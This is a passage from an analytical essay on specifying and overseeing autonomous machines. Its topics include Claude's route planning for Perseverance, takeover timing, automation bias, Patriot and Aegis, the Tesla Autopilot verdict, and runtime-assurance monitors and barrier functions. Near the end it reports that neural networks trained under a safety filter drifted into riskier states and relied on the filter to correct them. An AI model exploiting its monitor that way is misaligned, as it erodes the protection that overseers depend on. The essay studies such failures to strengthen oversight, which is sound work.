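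In December 2025, an AI model planned two drives for the Perseverance rover. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the model used orbital images and slope data to identify hazards, such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and plot a route with waypoints. Engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, before sending them. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later.

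Anthropic's Claude planned the rover's route but did not steer. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* explains that the rover's own navigation system steers around obstacles between waypoints, though it cannot see far ahead. The decisions are therefore divided into layers. Claude proposes the route, engineers approve it, and the navigation system chooses the exact path on the ground. Each layer passes the next a list of waypoints, which people can inspect before the rover moves.

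JPL and Anthropic describe the engineers' part differently. JPL says in its summary that the AI created the route without input from human route planners. Anthropic reports that engineers made minor changes, including one at a narrow corridor between sand ripples, which showed more clearly in ground-level images that the model did not have. Both accounts can be true if JPL means only the first draft. But the rover drove the corrected route, so the drives can't show how the uncorrected one would have turned out.

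A specification for this kind of work should define what information each layer must have and what it may decide. Here it might require that the planning model receive any ground-level images the engineers have. It should also define whether the engineers may edit a route or only accept or reject it. JPL's engineers estimate that the model will halve their route-planning time. If they come to rely on it, they will need to set aside enough of the saved time to check its routes.

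### The semantic gap

The shuttle's designers wanted to keep it from driving where it couldn't stop, but the condition they wrote was "at least 3 °C". Burton and colleagues call this difference between what designers intend and what they specify the semantic gap, and give three causes. The surroundings are too complicated and changeable to describe completely. The machine is complex and may change as it learns. It also takes over decisions that people used to make with judgement they never had to write down.

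Rules written for people leave much unstated. Under Britain's Highway Code, for example, drivers who have overtaken should move back to the left as soon as they can, but not cut in. Learners pick up what this means from an instructor, but an engineer has to choose a number. At 100 km/h, pulling in 20 metres ahead of the other car leaves its driver a gap of 0.7 seconds, which most would call cutting in. Waiting for a two-second gap, about 56 metres, is safer but keeps the car in the overtaking lane for longer, and the right distance depends on the rain, the traffic and the other car's speed.

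With machine learning, engineers can show the software thousands of good examples instead of writing the rule. Burton and colleagues argue that this shifts the problem from specifying the behaviour to demonstrating that the software learned what the engineers meant. Nobody wrote a rule for where the gallbladder robot should place a clip, so engineers can't check its clips against one.

A system's training may also have limits that no attribute in its ODD describes. The shuttle's table allows "cyclists", but its training images might include thousands of ordinary bicycles and no cargo bikes carrying children. Kim and colleagues tested their robot with red dye standing in for blood, a condition absent from its training, and it still performed well. That is encouraging, but a hospital could not use the result to determine how much blood would be too much, and engineers have no generally accepted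 method for setting that limit.

A learned system can also meet its specification for the wrong reason. Software that diagnoses disease from X-rays can score well by using an irrelevant difference between the images of sick and healthy patients, such as which hospital took them. If the specification covers only accuracy on test images, the software can pass and then fail at a hospital with different machines.

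Burton and colleagues describe several ways to narrow the gap. Developers can restrict the car to conditions they understand well, use learned components only for tightly defined tasks, and check those components' output against other sensors. Traffic lights could transmit their status so that the car doesn't have to rely on its cameras. These measures make the car less useful or more expensive. Developers also still have to specify what a car with no backup driver should do when no completely safe option is left, which is the hardest part of the specification.

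An easier precaution is to write the reason next to each limit. If the shuttle's table had given the limit as "at least 3 °C, so that the shuttle can always stop within five metres", a tester would have had a reason to try the brakes on the shaded stretch on a cold morning, instead of only checking the thermometer.

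## Settle who is in charge and how control is handed back

For each function, the authority entry states what the machine may do without a person's approval, who may start, stop and overrule it, and how a person gets control back. For example, a hospital shuttle's operating conditions may let it drive on a warm, clear morning, but the authority entry states whether it may pull away from a stop by itself or must wait for an attendant to press a button.

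In its 1992 guidance, the IAEA objects to describing a machine as having authority. Designers exercise control in advance through automation, while the plant's staff keep the authority to make judgements as events unfold. On this view, a pilot who struggles against an autopilot is disagreeing with an engineer who made a decision months earlier, without knowing what the weather would be.

### Advise, ask, warn or act

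Four arrangements cover most functions: the machine advises, acts once a person consents, acts unless a person vetoes it in time, or acts and then reports. These are levels 4 to 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. *Safety Evaluations of Adaptive Automation* (Higgins, O'Hara and Hughes, 2020) reproduces a similar list that American reactor reviewers use: manual control, shared operation, operation by consent, operation by exception, and fully automatic operation.

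As with the painkiller pump at levels 5 and 6, a machine that needs consent waits if nobody answers, and one that allows a veto goes ahead. Let p be the chance that an action the machine proposes is right, D the harm from leaving a needed action undone, and W the harm from taking a wrong one. When nobody answers, the consent scheme causes an average harm of p × D and the veto scheme (1 − p) × W. The veto scheme is therefore better if

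p × D > (1 − p) × W.

Even if only one in ten of the painkiller pump's proposed pauses is necessary, pausing without an answer is still better if a missed pause is more than nine times as bad as a needless one. A patient who stops breathing is far worse off than one who spends half an hour in pain. If software identifies the leaking steam generator correctly nine times in ten, it should still wait for the crew if isolating a healthy generator is more than nine times as bad as waiting.

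A veto also needs a usable window. If it expires before the operator has read the message, the function is fully automatic in practice.

Some experimental evidence supports requiring a person's consent for the last step. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control with two degrees of automation. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified the target, and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster in their monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. This suggests that making the release decision kept them alert, but it doesn't show that they chose targets better than the computer would have.

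The rights to start, stop and overrule a function can belong to different people, so the entry should list them separately.

| Function | Arrangement | Who starts it | Who can stop or overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a rover's drive | Advises | Engineers request a route | Engineers edit or reject the route |
| Isolating a steam generator | Acts on consent | The crew confirm which one is leaking | The crew pause the sequence or take over a step |
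| Leaving a shuttle stop | Acts unless vetoed | The shuttle, after a ten-second chime | Any passenger can stop it; only the attendant can release it |
| Pausing a painkiller | Acts and reports | The pump | The nurse can cancel the pause; only the nurse restarts the drug |

Giving every passenger a stop button makes sense because a stationary shuttle is usually safe. The same generosity would be dangerous with a ventilator.

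### Fixed, changed by the operator, or changed by the machine

A designer can fix authority in advance or let it change during the work. Researchers call automation adaptable when the operator makes the change and adaptive when the machine does, for example because the operator seems overloaded.

The reactor reviewers' guidance favours roles that the designer defines beforehand, because operators have fewer arrangements to learn and don't have to invent new ones when they are busy. Higgins and colleagues think the guidance should also acknowledge the benefit of letting operators tailor the automation to the situation.

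Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, describe a trade-off between letting operators decide when to hand over work and letting the machine decide. Making that decision adds to the operators' workload. If the machine decides, its behaviour becomes harder to predict, and experts who value their own skill may refuse to accept it.

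In one experiment, people supervised simulated air and ground robots while answering radio messages and watching a map for changes. They noticed the most changes when software took over identifying targets only if they had missed more than half of the map's changes. They noticed fewer when the software identified targets regardless of how they were doing, and fewest when they worked without it. Another study found that an advisory tool reduced military air traffic controllers' workload most when it came on only in heavy traffic.

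These results favour letting the machine adjust its own role, but Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo doubt the method would transfer directly to the field. Performance measures can take tens of seconds or minutes to reveal a problem, by which time the overload may have passed. Physiological measures such as heart rate respond faster, but nobody had shown they work reliably in rough conditions.

If a threshold is badly chosen, an operator's performance may hover around it, and the machine may take the task and return it every few seconds. A designer can use the same remedy as for the shuttle's rain limit, with one threshold for taking the task, a second for returning it, and a minimum time between changes. Higgins and colleagues found nothing in the reactor guidance on how long an arrangement should last, or how many different arrangements operators can keep track of.

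Operators can be given consent or a veto over the transfer of control itself. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo suggest that early systems should either get the operator's permission before taking over a task or announce the takeover and proceed unless the operator objects. They would exempt certain responses that protect the crew, which is sensible when the operator's answer would come too late.

### One supervisor with four robots, then eight

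Delegation lets the operator change how much authority the machine has without steering it. Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005), in *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, tested this with a simulated game of capture the flag. Each participant commanded a team of robots against a team of the same size, and could send robots to points on a map or call a "play", a ready-made behaviour such as patrolling the border.

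In the first of three experiments, plays raised the success rate and shortened the game when the opponent switched unpredictably between attack and defence. In the second, people did best when they could use both plays and manual control, though their workload rose slightly. The third compared eight interfaces, which differed in how much each command covered and how many robots it could apply to. Flexible interfaces gave better results with four robots but not with eight.

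Furukawa offers an explanation in *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface* (2005). Participants reported a higher workload with eight robots, and they had the most to decide with the most flexible interface: which kind of command, which robots, and then which play. Furukawa ran a computer model of the operators' work 1,000 times for each interface and team size and found a similar pattern. But Furukawa built the model assuming that people would have to intervene more often with eight robots and would take longer to choose among more options. The model's agreement with the experiment therefore adds little to the participants' reports.

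A specification that lets one person supervise several machines should state the maximum number, and someone should test that limit under difficult operating conditions. The advantage that justified an interface with four machines can disappear with eight.

Some kinds of delegation need less of the supervisor's attention during the work. Miller's *Delegation Architectures* distinguishes five kinds: setting a goal, giving a plan, ruling things out, requiring things, and setting priorities. A hospital could tell its delivery robots to get the samples to the laboratory by noon, use the east corridor, keep out of the children's ward, stop at every fire door, and carry blood before linen. The last three instructions can stay in force for months, so the supervisor doesn't have to repeat them for each trip.

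### Handover as a time budget

A handover to a person can work only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time before harm.

If a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) warns its driver ten seconds before it would reach a blocked lane, the driver has 300 metres in which to react and stop. Firm braking on a dry road, at 6 metres per second squared, stops the car in 30² ÷ (2 × 6) = 75 metres, so the driver must start braking within 225 metres, or 7.5 seconds. On a wet road that allows only 4 metres per second squared, the car needs about 113 metres to stop and the driver has 6.25 seconds. In that time the driver has to look up, find the obstacle, decide what to do and reach the pedal.

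Zhang and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) tested 26 drivers in a simulator and set no deadline for taking over. The median takeover time was about 4.6 seconds when drivers had been monitoring the car and 6.1 seconds when they had been reading a magazine. The slowest takeover took almost 26 seconds.

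| Takeover time | Distance covered first | Distance to spare, dry road | Distance to spare, wet road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 s (average of 129 studies) | 81 m | 144 m | 107 m |
| 4.6 s (median, monitoring) | 138 m | 87 m | 50 m |
| 6.1 s (median, reading) | 183 m | 42 m | 5 m |
| 25.7 s (slowest) | 771 m | None | None |

Eriksson and Stanton's drivers knew there was no emergency, so they would probably react faster to a real alarm. Even so, if everyone reacted as the drivers who were reading did, nearly half would hit the obstacle on the wet road. The slow drivers matter more than the average one. If a fleet issues 1,000 takeover requests a day and one driver in twenty is too slow, 50 handovers fail each day.

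A designer also can't count on the driver watching the road before the system hands back control. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) note that some earlier studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road with partial automation on, while others did not.

Drivers can take back the wheel well before they have full control of the car. Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed roughly 35 to 40 seconds after a takeover to steady their steering. At 30 metres a second, the car travels more than a kilometre in that time.

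More time does not help an operator who never works out what is wrong. In 2009, ice on Air France Flight 447 caused inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot switched off over the Atlantic. The crew had more than four minutes before the aircraft hit the water, but they put it into a stall and did not recover. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, attribute the crash to both human error and poor design, including a flurry of alerts that made it extremely hard to recognise what was happening.

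The specification should therefore state what the operator sees first, how long the machine keeps control after the warning, what counts as taking over, and what happens if nobody takes over. A hand on the wheel is weak evidence that the driver has understood the problem. When a person hands control to the machine, it should take control only if its operating conditions are met, and should confirm that it has done so.

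A clear announcement avoids the worst case, in which each side believes that the other is in control. In *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021) had 20 people drive a simulated rescue robot, which they could switch between manual and autonomous driving. For half of them, the robot could also make the switch. An alarm, a synthetic voice and a message on the screen announced every change. In the group whose robot could make the switch, trust and understanding grew over five trials, although the researchers measured both by questionnaire.

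### Why a person in the loop may not help

Bainbridge's 1983 paper explains why operators often do badly when they have to take over. Skills fade without use, so an operator who takes over from a machine is out of practice and typically faces an unusual problem. People also can't stay alert for rare events much longer than half an hour. If a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator will struggle to judge whether those decisions are right.

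Recent medical evidence supports the first point. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues examined Polish doctors who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they started using AI. The study compared different patients at different times, so something else may have caused part of the drop. But the doctors had used the AI for only a few months, and a plant may run its automation for decades.

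Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined 18 experiments to examine the effects of automating more of the work. Routine performance improved and workload fell, but people became less aware of the situation and coped worse when the automation failed. These problems were most likely when the automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions.

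Some researchers doubt that such results carry over to a real control room. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and they have reservations about using experimental data to predict how people will perform in the complex ones. The meta-analysis is a good reason to test what operators do when the automation fails, but it can't show how much worse a particular crew will perform.

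Automation bias can defeat oversight even if the operator is skilled and awake. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe a simulated battle in which people matched friendly units to enemy targets. Some received only organised information, such as the distances between units. Others received recommendations as a ranked list, the top three options or a single best choice. Correct recommendations made people faster and more accurate. When the recommendations were wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three formats, but not among people who had received only information.

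The harm was greater when the aid was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60%. People had less reason to check the better aid, so they followed it more often when it was wrong. Improving a machine can therefore make people less likely to catch its remaining mistakes, though the total number of mistakes may still fall.

Qazi and colleagues found a similar effect with a chatbot in 2025. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases along with diagnostic advice from a language model. Half of the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The diagnostic accuracy of this group was 73%, compared with 85% for the others. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically.

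Evidence from other dangerous work is thinner. By mid-2026 few nuclear regulators had used AI on a large scale to review safety analyses, so nobody could yet measure whether it made their reviewers less watchful.

### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis both track aircraft and missiles and can shoot them down. Kahn and colleagues show that the two systems have very similar modes. Each has one mode in which the system picks out threats and a person decides whether to fire, and another in which it fires by itself unless a person stops it. But the Army and Navy used the systems in opposite ways.

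The Army preferred to operate Patriot automatically because it was faster, and its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default. Critics said that training emphasised rote drills over judgement. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them it misclassified allied aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, but the consent step did not prevent the engagement because a person approved firing at a wrongly identified target.

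The Navy tended to leave decisions to people. Several qualified sailors take part in identifying a target, even when Aegis could do it automatically, and training material warned them that the identification equipment might be faulty. Yet in 1988 the crew of the Vincennes, an Aegis ship, shot down an airliner. Kahn and colleagues report that Aegis had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, did not take in what it showed.

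A few accidents over decades can't establish which practice is safer, especially as one system defends ships and the other defends positions on land. But they show that a list of modes doesn't fully specify who has authority. The entry should also name the default mode, who may change it, and what the operator must check before consenting. The Patriot operators, for example, needed some evidence of the aircraft's identity from a source other than the system that required their approval.

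### Do not return the task to the operator

The IAEA advises against returning an automated task to a person when the automation fails, if possible. Designers usually automate a task because it exceeds human ability, and it is no easier after a failure. Operators' skills also decline. The agency calls it "a prime example of poor design" to hand many tasks to an unsuspecting operator.

ONR takes a similar position for British nuclear sites: designers should minimise dependence on human action to keep a plant in a stable, safe state or return it to one. They have several ways to do this:

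- A second machine can take over, preferably one of a different design so that the same fault does not disable both.
- The first machine can fail gradually, losing some functions while it keeps the vital ones.
- The system can put itself into a safe state that needs nobody's help, and call a person afterwards.

The third is often the cheapest. A car whose driver does not respond can slow down and stop. The painkiller pump already does this when it loses the sensor's signal, which gives the nurse time to examine the patient. An aircraft over an ocean has no such safe state within reach, so its designers must rely more on the other two. These cost money, and the IAEA warns that extra equipment needs extra maintenance, during which people make mistakes that can reduce reliability.

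The words "if possible" allow exceptions. If the software that isolates a steam generator stalls halfway, the crew might close the remaining valves by hand. The IAEA's main reason against human back-up does not apply here, since crews already do this work. The designers still have to show that the crew can see which valves are open, have practised recently, and can finish before the leak does serious harm. Designers of a driverless car could not show the same for control-centre staff steering it around a pedestrian.

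### What training, workload and better screens can restore

This evidence does not show that human oversight always fails, because the operators in many of these cases had poor displays, little practice or too much to do, and their employers could have changed that. Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users, consistent design, and regular reviews of an organisation's policies on using its machines. The crashes of two Boeing 737 Max airliners, which killed 346 people, support the first two recommendations. Boeing had added software that could move the aircraft's nose down. Pilots could override it, but Boeing had told them little about it, and they did not react as the company had assumed.

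Experiments also suggest that dividing the work differently between people and automation can help. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission review found that automation that changes its role during the work improved people's performance and their understanding of the machine. Such automation also helped them recognise failures and recover, though research on this was limited. In the battle simulation, giving people information without a recommendation avoided most of the harm from bad advice.

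There is less evidence that reminders to pay attention work. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars to add more prominent alerts and to suspend automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly ignored them. Four months later, the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into whether the changes had worked. The Pakistani doctors still made errors after their course, although without an untrained group for comparison nobody can tell how many errors it prevented.

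A company that relies on operators to catch the machine's mistakes should therefore measure how many they catch. It can plant faults without warning in ordinary shifts on a simulator, at the workload and staffing the specification allows. If operators catch 12 of 20 planted faults, the best estimate is 60%, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. The safety calculation should use a figure near the bottom of that range, and the designers have to handle the remaining faults without relying on the operators.

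## Make the machine keep to its limits

The owner's manual for Tesla's 2019 Model S stated that Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane, was only for use on highways and limited-access roads by a fully attentive driver. But the car let drivers switch it on elsewhere. Written conditions protect people only if something stops the machine when they aren't met, so a specification also has to state what will detect a breach and what will happen next.

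### A limit in the manual but not in the car

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on along a mostly unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on such roads, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph while the car kept steering. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car's sensors detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet, but the car did not warn him or brake. It hit the Chevrolet, which struck two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

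The car did enforce one of its conditions, that the driver pay attention, but only weakly. A driver who ignored enough warnings got a "strikeout", which locked Autopilot out. McGee had 23 of these in three months. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot, so each lockout was only a brief interruption. On the day of the crash he had already had one strikeout, and one more chime would have triggered another.

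After investigating a fatal 2016 Tesla crash, the National Transportation Safety Board had already recommended that carmakers add safeguards limiting automated control to the conditions they designed it for, and find better ways to sense whether drivers were paying attention. The board investigates US accidents but cannot order companies to change their products. It wrote to six carmakers and, according to the court, Tesla did not respond. Tesla says the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), later rejected those recommendations.

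NHTSA's investigation found that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to ensure that drivers paid attention and used it appropriately. Tesla's December 2023 recall addressed attention with stronger alerts and suspensions, but still did not confine Autosteer to the roads it was designed for. Mary Cummings, the engineer who had proposed certifying machines, was an expert witness for the victims' side. She thought that with the recall's changes, the car would probably have suspended McGee from using Autopilot on the day of the crash.

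On 1 August 2025 a Florida jury returned a verdict of $243 million against Tesla (Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025)). The jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla, according to Fintool, and $200 million of the total was punitive damages. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) says the main alleged defects were that Autopilot was not restricted to suitable roads and that its checks on attention were weak. It suggests that the jury accepted both allegations.

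Tesla (2025) blames McGee alone. In its post-trial motion, it argued that industry guidance left drivers to decide where to use this kind of system. More than 70 models offered driver assistance in 2019, and by Tesla's count only one, a hands-free Cadillac, used geofencing, which restricts a function by location. Tesla thought a geofence would add little because Autopilot followed lane markings rather than maps, and that it would deprive drivers of a safety feature on other roads. It also argued that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator.

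The argument about maps is hard to reconcile with the 45 mph cap. The car applied that cap only on roads other than highways and limited-access roads, so its software already had some way of distinguishing between road types. Tesla's argument about the cause of the crash is stronger. The victims' experts accepted that a geofence would not have prevented McGee from accelerating, and Cummings conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone in a car without Autopilot. He might also have been less willing to do so if he had to steer, but nobody can establish that now.

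A federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla's appeal, which business groups support, is still pending. In its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that if adding one safety feature exposes a company to liability for leaving out others, companies will add fewer. A Florida bill to limit such liability died in committee in March, Electrek reports.

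Tesla has settled other cases, including one over a fatal 2023 crash into a parked fire truck (Lambert (2026), in *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*). It has also retired the Autopilot name. Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal "Autopilot" Crash* (2026) notes that the successor, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), has a much broader operational design domain. By broadening that domain, a company can close the gap between where the manual says to use the system and where the car allows it, without making the car enforce any new limits.

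A geofence also doesn't determine what happens when a person overrides the machine's limit. The safety board found that a Tesla driver who crashed into a house in Texas, killing a 76-year-old woman, had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden the system (Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). In McGee's car, pressing the accelerator removed the speed cap but left the steering on. The authority entry should therefore state, for each limit, whether the operator can override it and which functions keep running if they do.

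### A simple monitor over a complicated controller

Runtime assurance is a way of enforcing limits while a machine works. It needs a complex controller that does the job, a simple back-up that can make the machine safe, and a monitor that chooses between them. The monitor passes on the complex controller's command as long as the machine would stay within its limits, and otherwise hands over to the back-up.

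Engineers have to verify the monitor and the back-up but can leave the complex controller unverified. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* that the controller could be a neural network, ordinary software or a person. The F-16's ground-avoidance system, for example, monitors a pilot. Spacecraft have long had a crude version of this arrangement called safe mode, which responds to a fault by turning the solar panels to the Sun and trying to contact Earth.

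Suppose a small delivery robot must not hit anything in a corridor. Its back-up simply brakes. The monitor has to switch while braking can still work, so its rule comes from the distance the robot needs to stop. Between the moment an obstacle comes too close and the moment the brakes bite, the robot travels its speed v multiplied by the delay t. It then covers v² ÷ 2a while braking at a deceleration a. What remains of the gap must be larger than a safety margin:

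gap − v × t − v² ÷ 2a > margin.

At 0.5 metres per second, the robot covers 0.1 metres during the 0.2-second delay. It then needs 0.25 metres to stop, braking at 0.5 metres per second squared. Adding a margin of 0.1 metres gives 0.45 metres. If the gap is larger than that, the robot follows any command from the complex controller. Otherwise, it brakes.

At one metre a second the same robot would need 1.3 metres, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. The delay must also include the time between checks. A monitor that checks only twice a second could let the robot travel another 0.25 metres before detecting anything, which is more than the margin.

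### Slowing down before the limit

The switching rule does nothing until the last moment and then brakes as hard as it can, which is unpleasant if the robot is carrying soup. A control barrier function applies the same idea continuously. It is a quantity, usually written h, that engineers calculate from the machine's position and speed. It is positive inside the limits, zero at the boundary and negative outside. The rule is that h may fall only at a rate proportional to how much of it is left:

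rate of change of h ≥ −k × h.

As h approaches zero, the permitted rate does too, so the machine never crosses the boundary.

For the delivery robot, let h be the gap minus 0.2 metres, where the 0.2 metres covers the margin and the distance travelled during the delay. The gap to a stationary obstacle shrinks at the robot's own speed, so the rule becomes v ≤ k × (gap − 0.2). The choice of k is limited by the brakes, which can slow the robot by at most 0.5 metres per second squared. With k at 1 per second, the rule never requires more braking than that. With k at 2, it would require up to twice as much, and the guarantee would not hold.

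| Gap to the obstacle | Fastest speed under the switching rule | Fastest speed under the barrier function |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m/s (the robot's top speed) | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.7 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.45 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.25 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 0.36 m/s | 0.1 m/s |
| 0.2 m | 0.23 m/s | Stopped |

The barrier function gives a smoother ride but keeps the robot further from obstacles, which may be inconvenient if it needs to pull up beside a bed.

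When a machine can do more than speed up and slow down, a barrier function can interfere less than a switch. The software searches for the permitted command closest to the controller's original command. If the robot is about to clip a trolley, a slight turn might be enough to avoid it without changing the speed the controller set.

In *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, Altunkaya and Özkol (2025) applied the method to a simulated F-16. Their version saves computing time by working from the aircraft's present state instead of repeatedly predicting its path. It avoided the ground in 849 of 850 random dives. The one failure is a reminder that a mathematical guarantee covers only the cases that meet its assumptions, including the assumption that at least one command would save the aircraft.

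### Satellites whose operators set the limits

The US Air Force Research Laboratory's STARS programme combined these methods for a hypothetical mission in which small satellites fly around another satellite to inspect it. A neural network, trained by trial and error in simulation, chooses how to fire the thrusters. A runtime assurance filter checks each command, and changes it if necessary, before it reaches the thrusters.

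The filter that Hobbs and colleagues describe enforces 14 limits at once. Some prevent collisions, such as a minimum distance from other satellites and a speed limit that tightens on approach. Others protect the satellite by keeping its sensors pointed away from the Sun, its battery charged and its parts at a safe temperature. Most are written as barrier functions, but the limit on total fuel use does not fit that form, so a switching rule enforces it.

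Operators on the ground supervise through a screen where they can change a limit's value, turn it off or move it up or down a list of priorities. The ranking matters because limits can conflict. For example, pointing the antenna at a ground station may turn the solar panels away from the Sun, so somebody has to decide in advance which should take priority. The operators can also choose among networks trained for different priorities, such as saving fuel, or override the network with scripted commands. A planned timeline feature would show when the filter intervened and why.

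This gives operators far more say than a manual does, and the machine then keeps to the limits they chose. But it also lets them easily remove the protection. If an operator in a hurry turns off the minimum distance, an unverified neural network could fly the spacecraft into another satellite. A specification for such a system should set outer bounds that only engineers can change, let operators adjust the limits inside those bounds, and require a record of each change.

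Hobbs and colleagues tested the network and filter on drones that imitated satellites in orbit, and the system stayed on task and within its limits despite disturbances. On processors suitable for spacecraft, the network and most versions of the filter each ran in less than two milliseconds, easily fast enough for a system that issues ten commands a second. But no study of the screen had yet included experienced spacecraft operators, so there is no evidence on whether they would set the limits well.

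Unless the researchers penalised them for each intervention, networks trained with the filter in place drifted into riskier situations and depended on the filter to correct them. Some F-16 test pilots expected to do something similar. The finding about the networks applies well beyond space, so engineers should count how often a monitor intervenes and investigate if the number rises, even if nothing has gone wrong. A monitor that was meant to act once a month but acts every hour has become part of the normal controls, a role it wasn't designed for.

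### Checking every choice in advance

A runtime monitor catches a bad command as it happens. If the decision-maker follows written rules, engineers can also use a model checker to look for bad decisions before the machine starts work. A model checker is software that works through every situation a program can reach and reports any that breaks a stated property.

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a design that suits this method. Its example is a rover that patrols a store of low-level radioactive waste, taking readings at a series of waypoints. The rover must keep its distance from the steel drums and avoid areas of high radiation if it can. A rule-based program stores statements about the rover's situation, called beliefs, such as "there is an obstacle ahead", and uses them to choose among plans that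 people wrote beforehand. Machine learning does narrower jobs, such as classifying camera images.

Suppose the program has five waypoints and three beliefs that can each be true or false: the route is blocked, radiation is high, and a drum is too close. That makes 5 × 2³ = 40 situations. A rule might tell the rover to skip to the next waypoint whenever the route is blocked. If the next waypoint is beside a drum, the rule sends the rover too close, but only when an obstacle is in one particular place. A hundred test drives might never produce that combination, but the model checker will find it and list the steps that lead to it. But the number of situations doubles with each added belief, so 20 beliefs would make more than five million.

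The engineers then need to be clear about what they have proved. Many model checkers examine a simplified copy of a program, which may differ from the real one. The checker that Luckcuck and colleagues recommend avoids this problem by examining the program the rover will run. But the proof still covers only the program's beliefs and choices. It might show that the rover never chooses to go to a waypoint it believes is too close to a drum. If the camera software reports an empty floor where a drum is standing, the rover can drive into the drum without contradicting the proof.

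The evidence entry should therefore record the property in plain words, the version of the program, and what the engineers assumed about the sensors. With the proposed design, a regulator's inspector could ask why the rover can't go to a certain waypoint, and the program would try the instruction internally and report which rule prevented it. Luckcuck and colleagues had not yet built the system when they published the idea.

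Proving how a neural network will behave is much harder, because it has no written rules to work through. Hobbs and colleagues describe one success, a proof that a small network would always dock a simulated satellite and never do so too fast. The proof covered movement in two dimensions from a limited starting area. They consider it state of the art, but also a sign of how far such methods are from handling larger systems.

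### Keep learned components out of safety functions

If nobody can verify a learned component, the cautious course is to make sure safety does not depend on it. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and agencies in Australia, Britain and other allied countries issued principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. The agencies advise against letting AI such as large language models make safety decisions there, and tell operators to keep people accountable and plan for the AI's failure.

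For the delivery robot, this would mean letting a neural network plan the route and steer, but having a separate monitor, made up of a laser scanner and a few lines of ordinary code, trigger the brakes. The network and the monitor should share as little as possible. If both rely on one camera, a smear on the lens disables both. The monitor also needs its own path to the brakes, so that a fault or an intruder in the navigation software cannot stop it from braking.

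A separate, simple monitor can't tell a child from a cardboard box, so it stops the robot for both, and staff who keep having to rescue the robot may disable the monitor. Tesla argued similarly in court that a car braking for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake for nothing, and the car behind may hit it. A reasonable compromise is to let the learned component add caution but never remove it, though this works only where stopping is safe. For example, the component may slow the robot because it recognises a child, but it may not cancel a stop because it has classified the obstacle as a box.

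Some researchers want to go further and let the monitor learn. Litton, Drusinsky and Michael (2024), in *Discovering Decision Manifolds to Assure Trusted Autonomous Systems*, observe that correct behaviour is easy to write down for a traffic light, where red must follow yellow, but that nobody can list every right and wrong response for a driverless car. They use a simulator to search for cases near the boundary between right and wrong responses, then train a model on them to recognise incorrect behaviour. They suggest using the model during operation as well as in testing.

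The search seems more valuable than the learned monitor. It can find rare failures that ordinary testing would miss, and engineers can use them to correct a hand-written limit. A monitor that learned from the simulator would reproduce the simulator's errors, and it would be hard to check for the same reason as the controller it was supposed to guard.

### What a monitor misses

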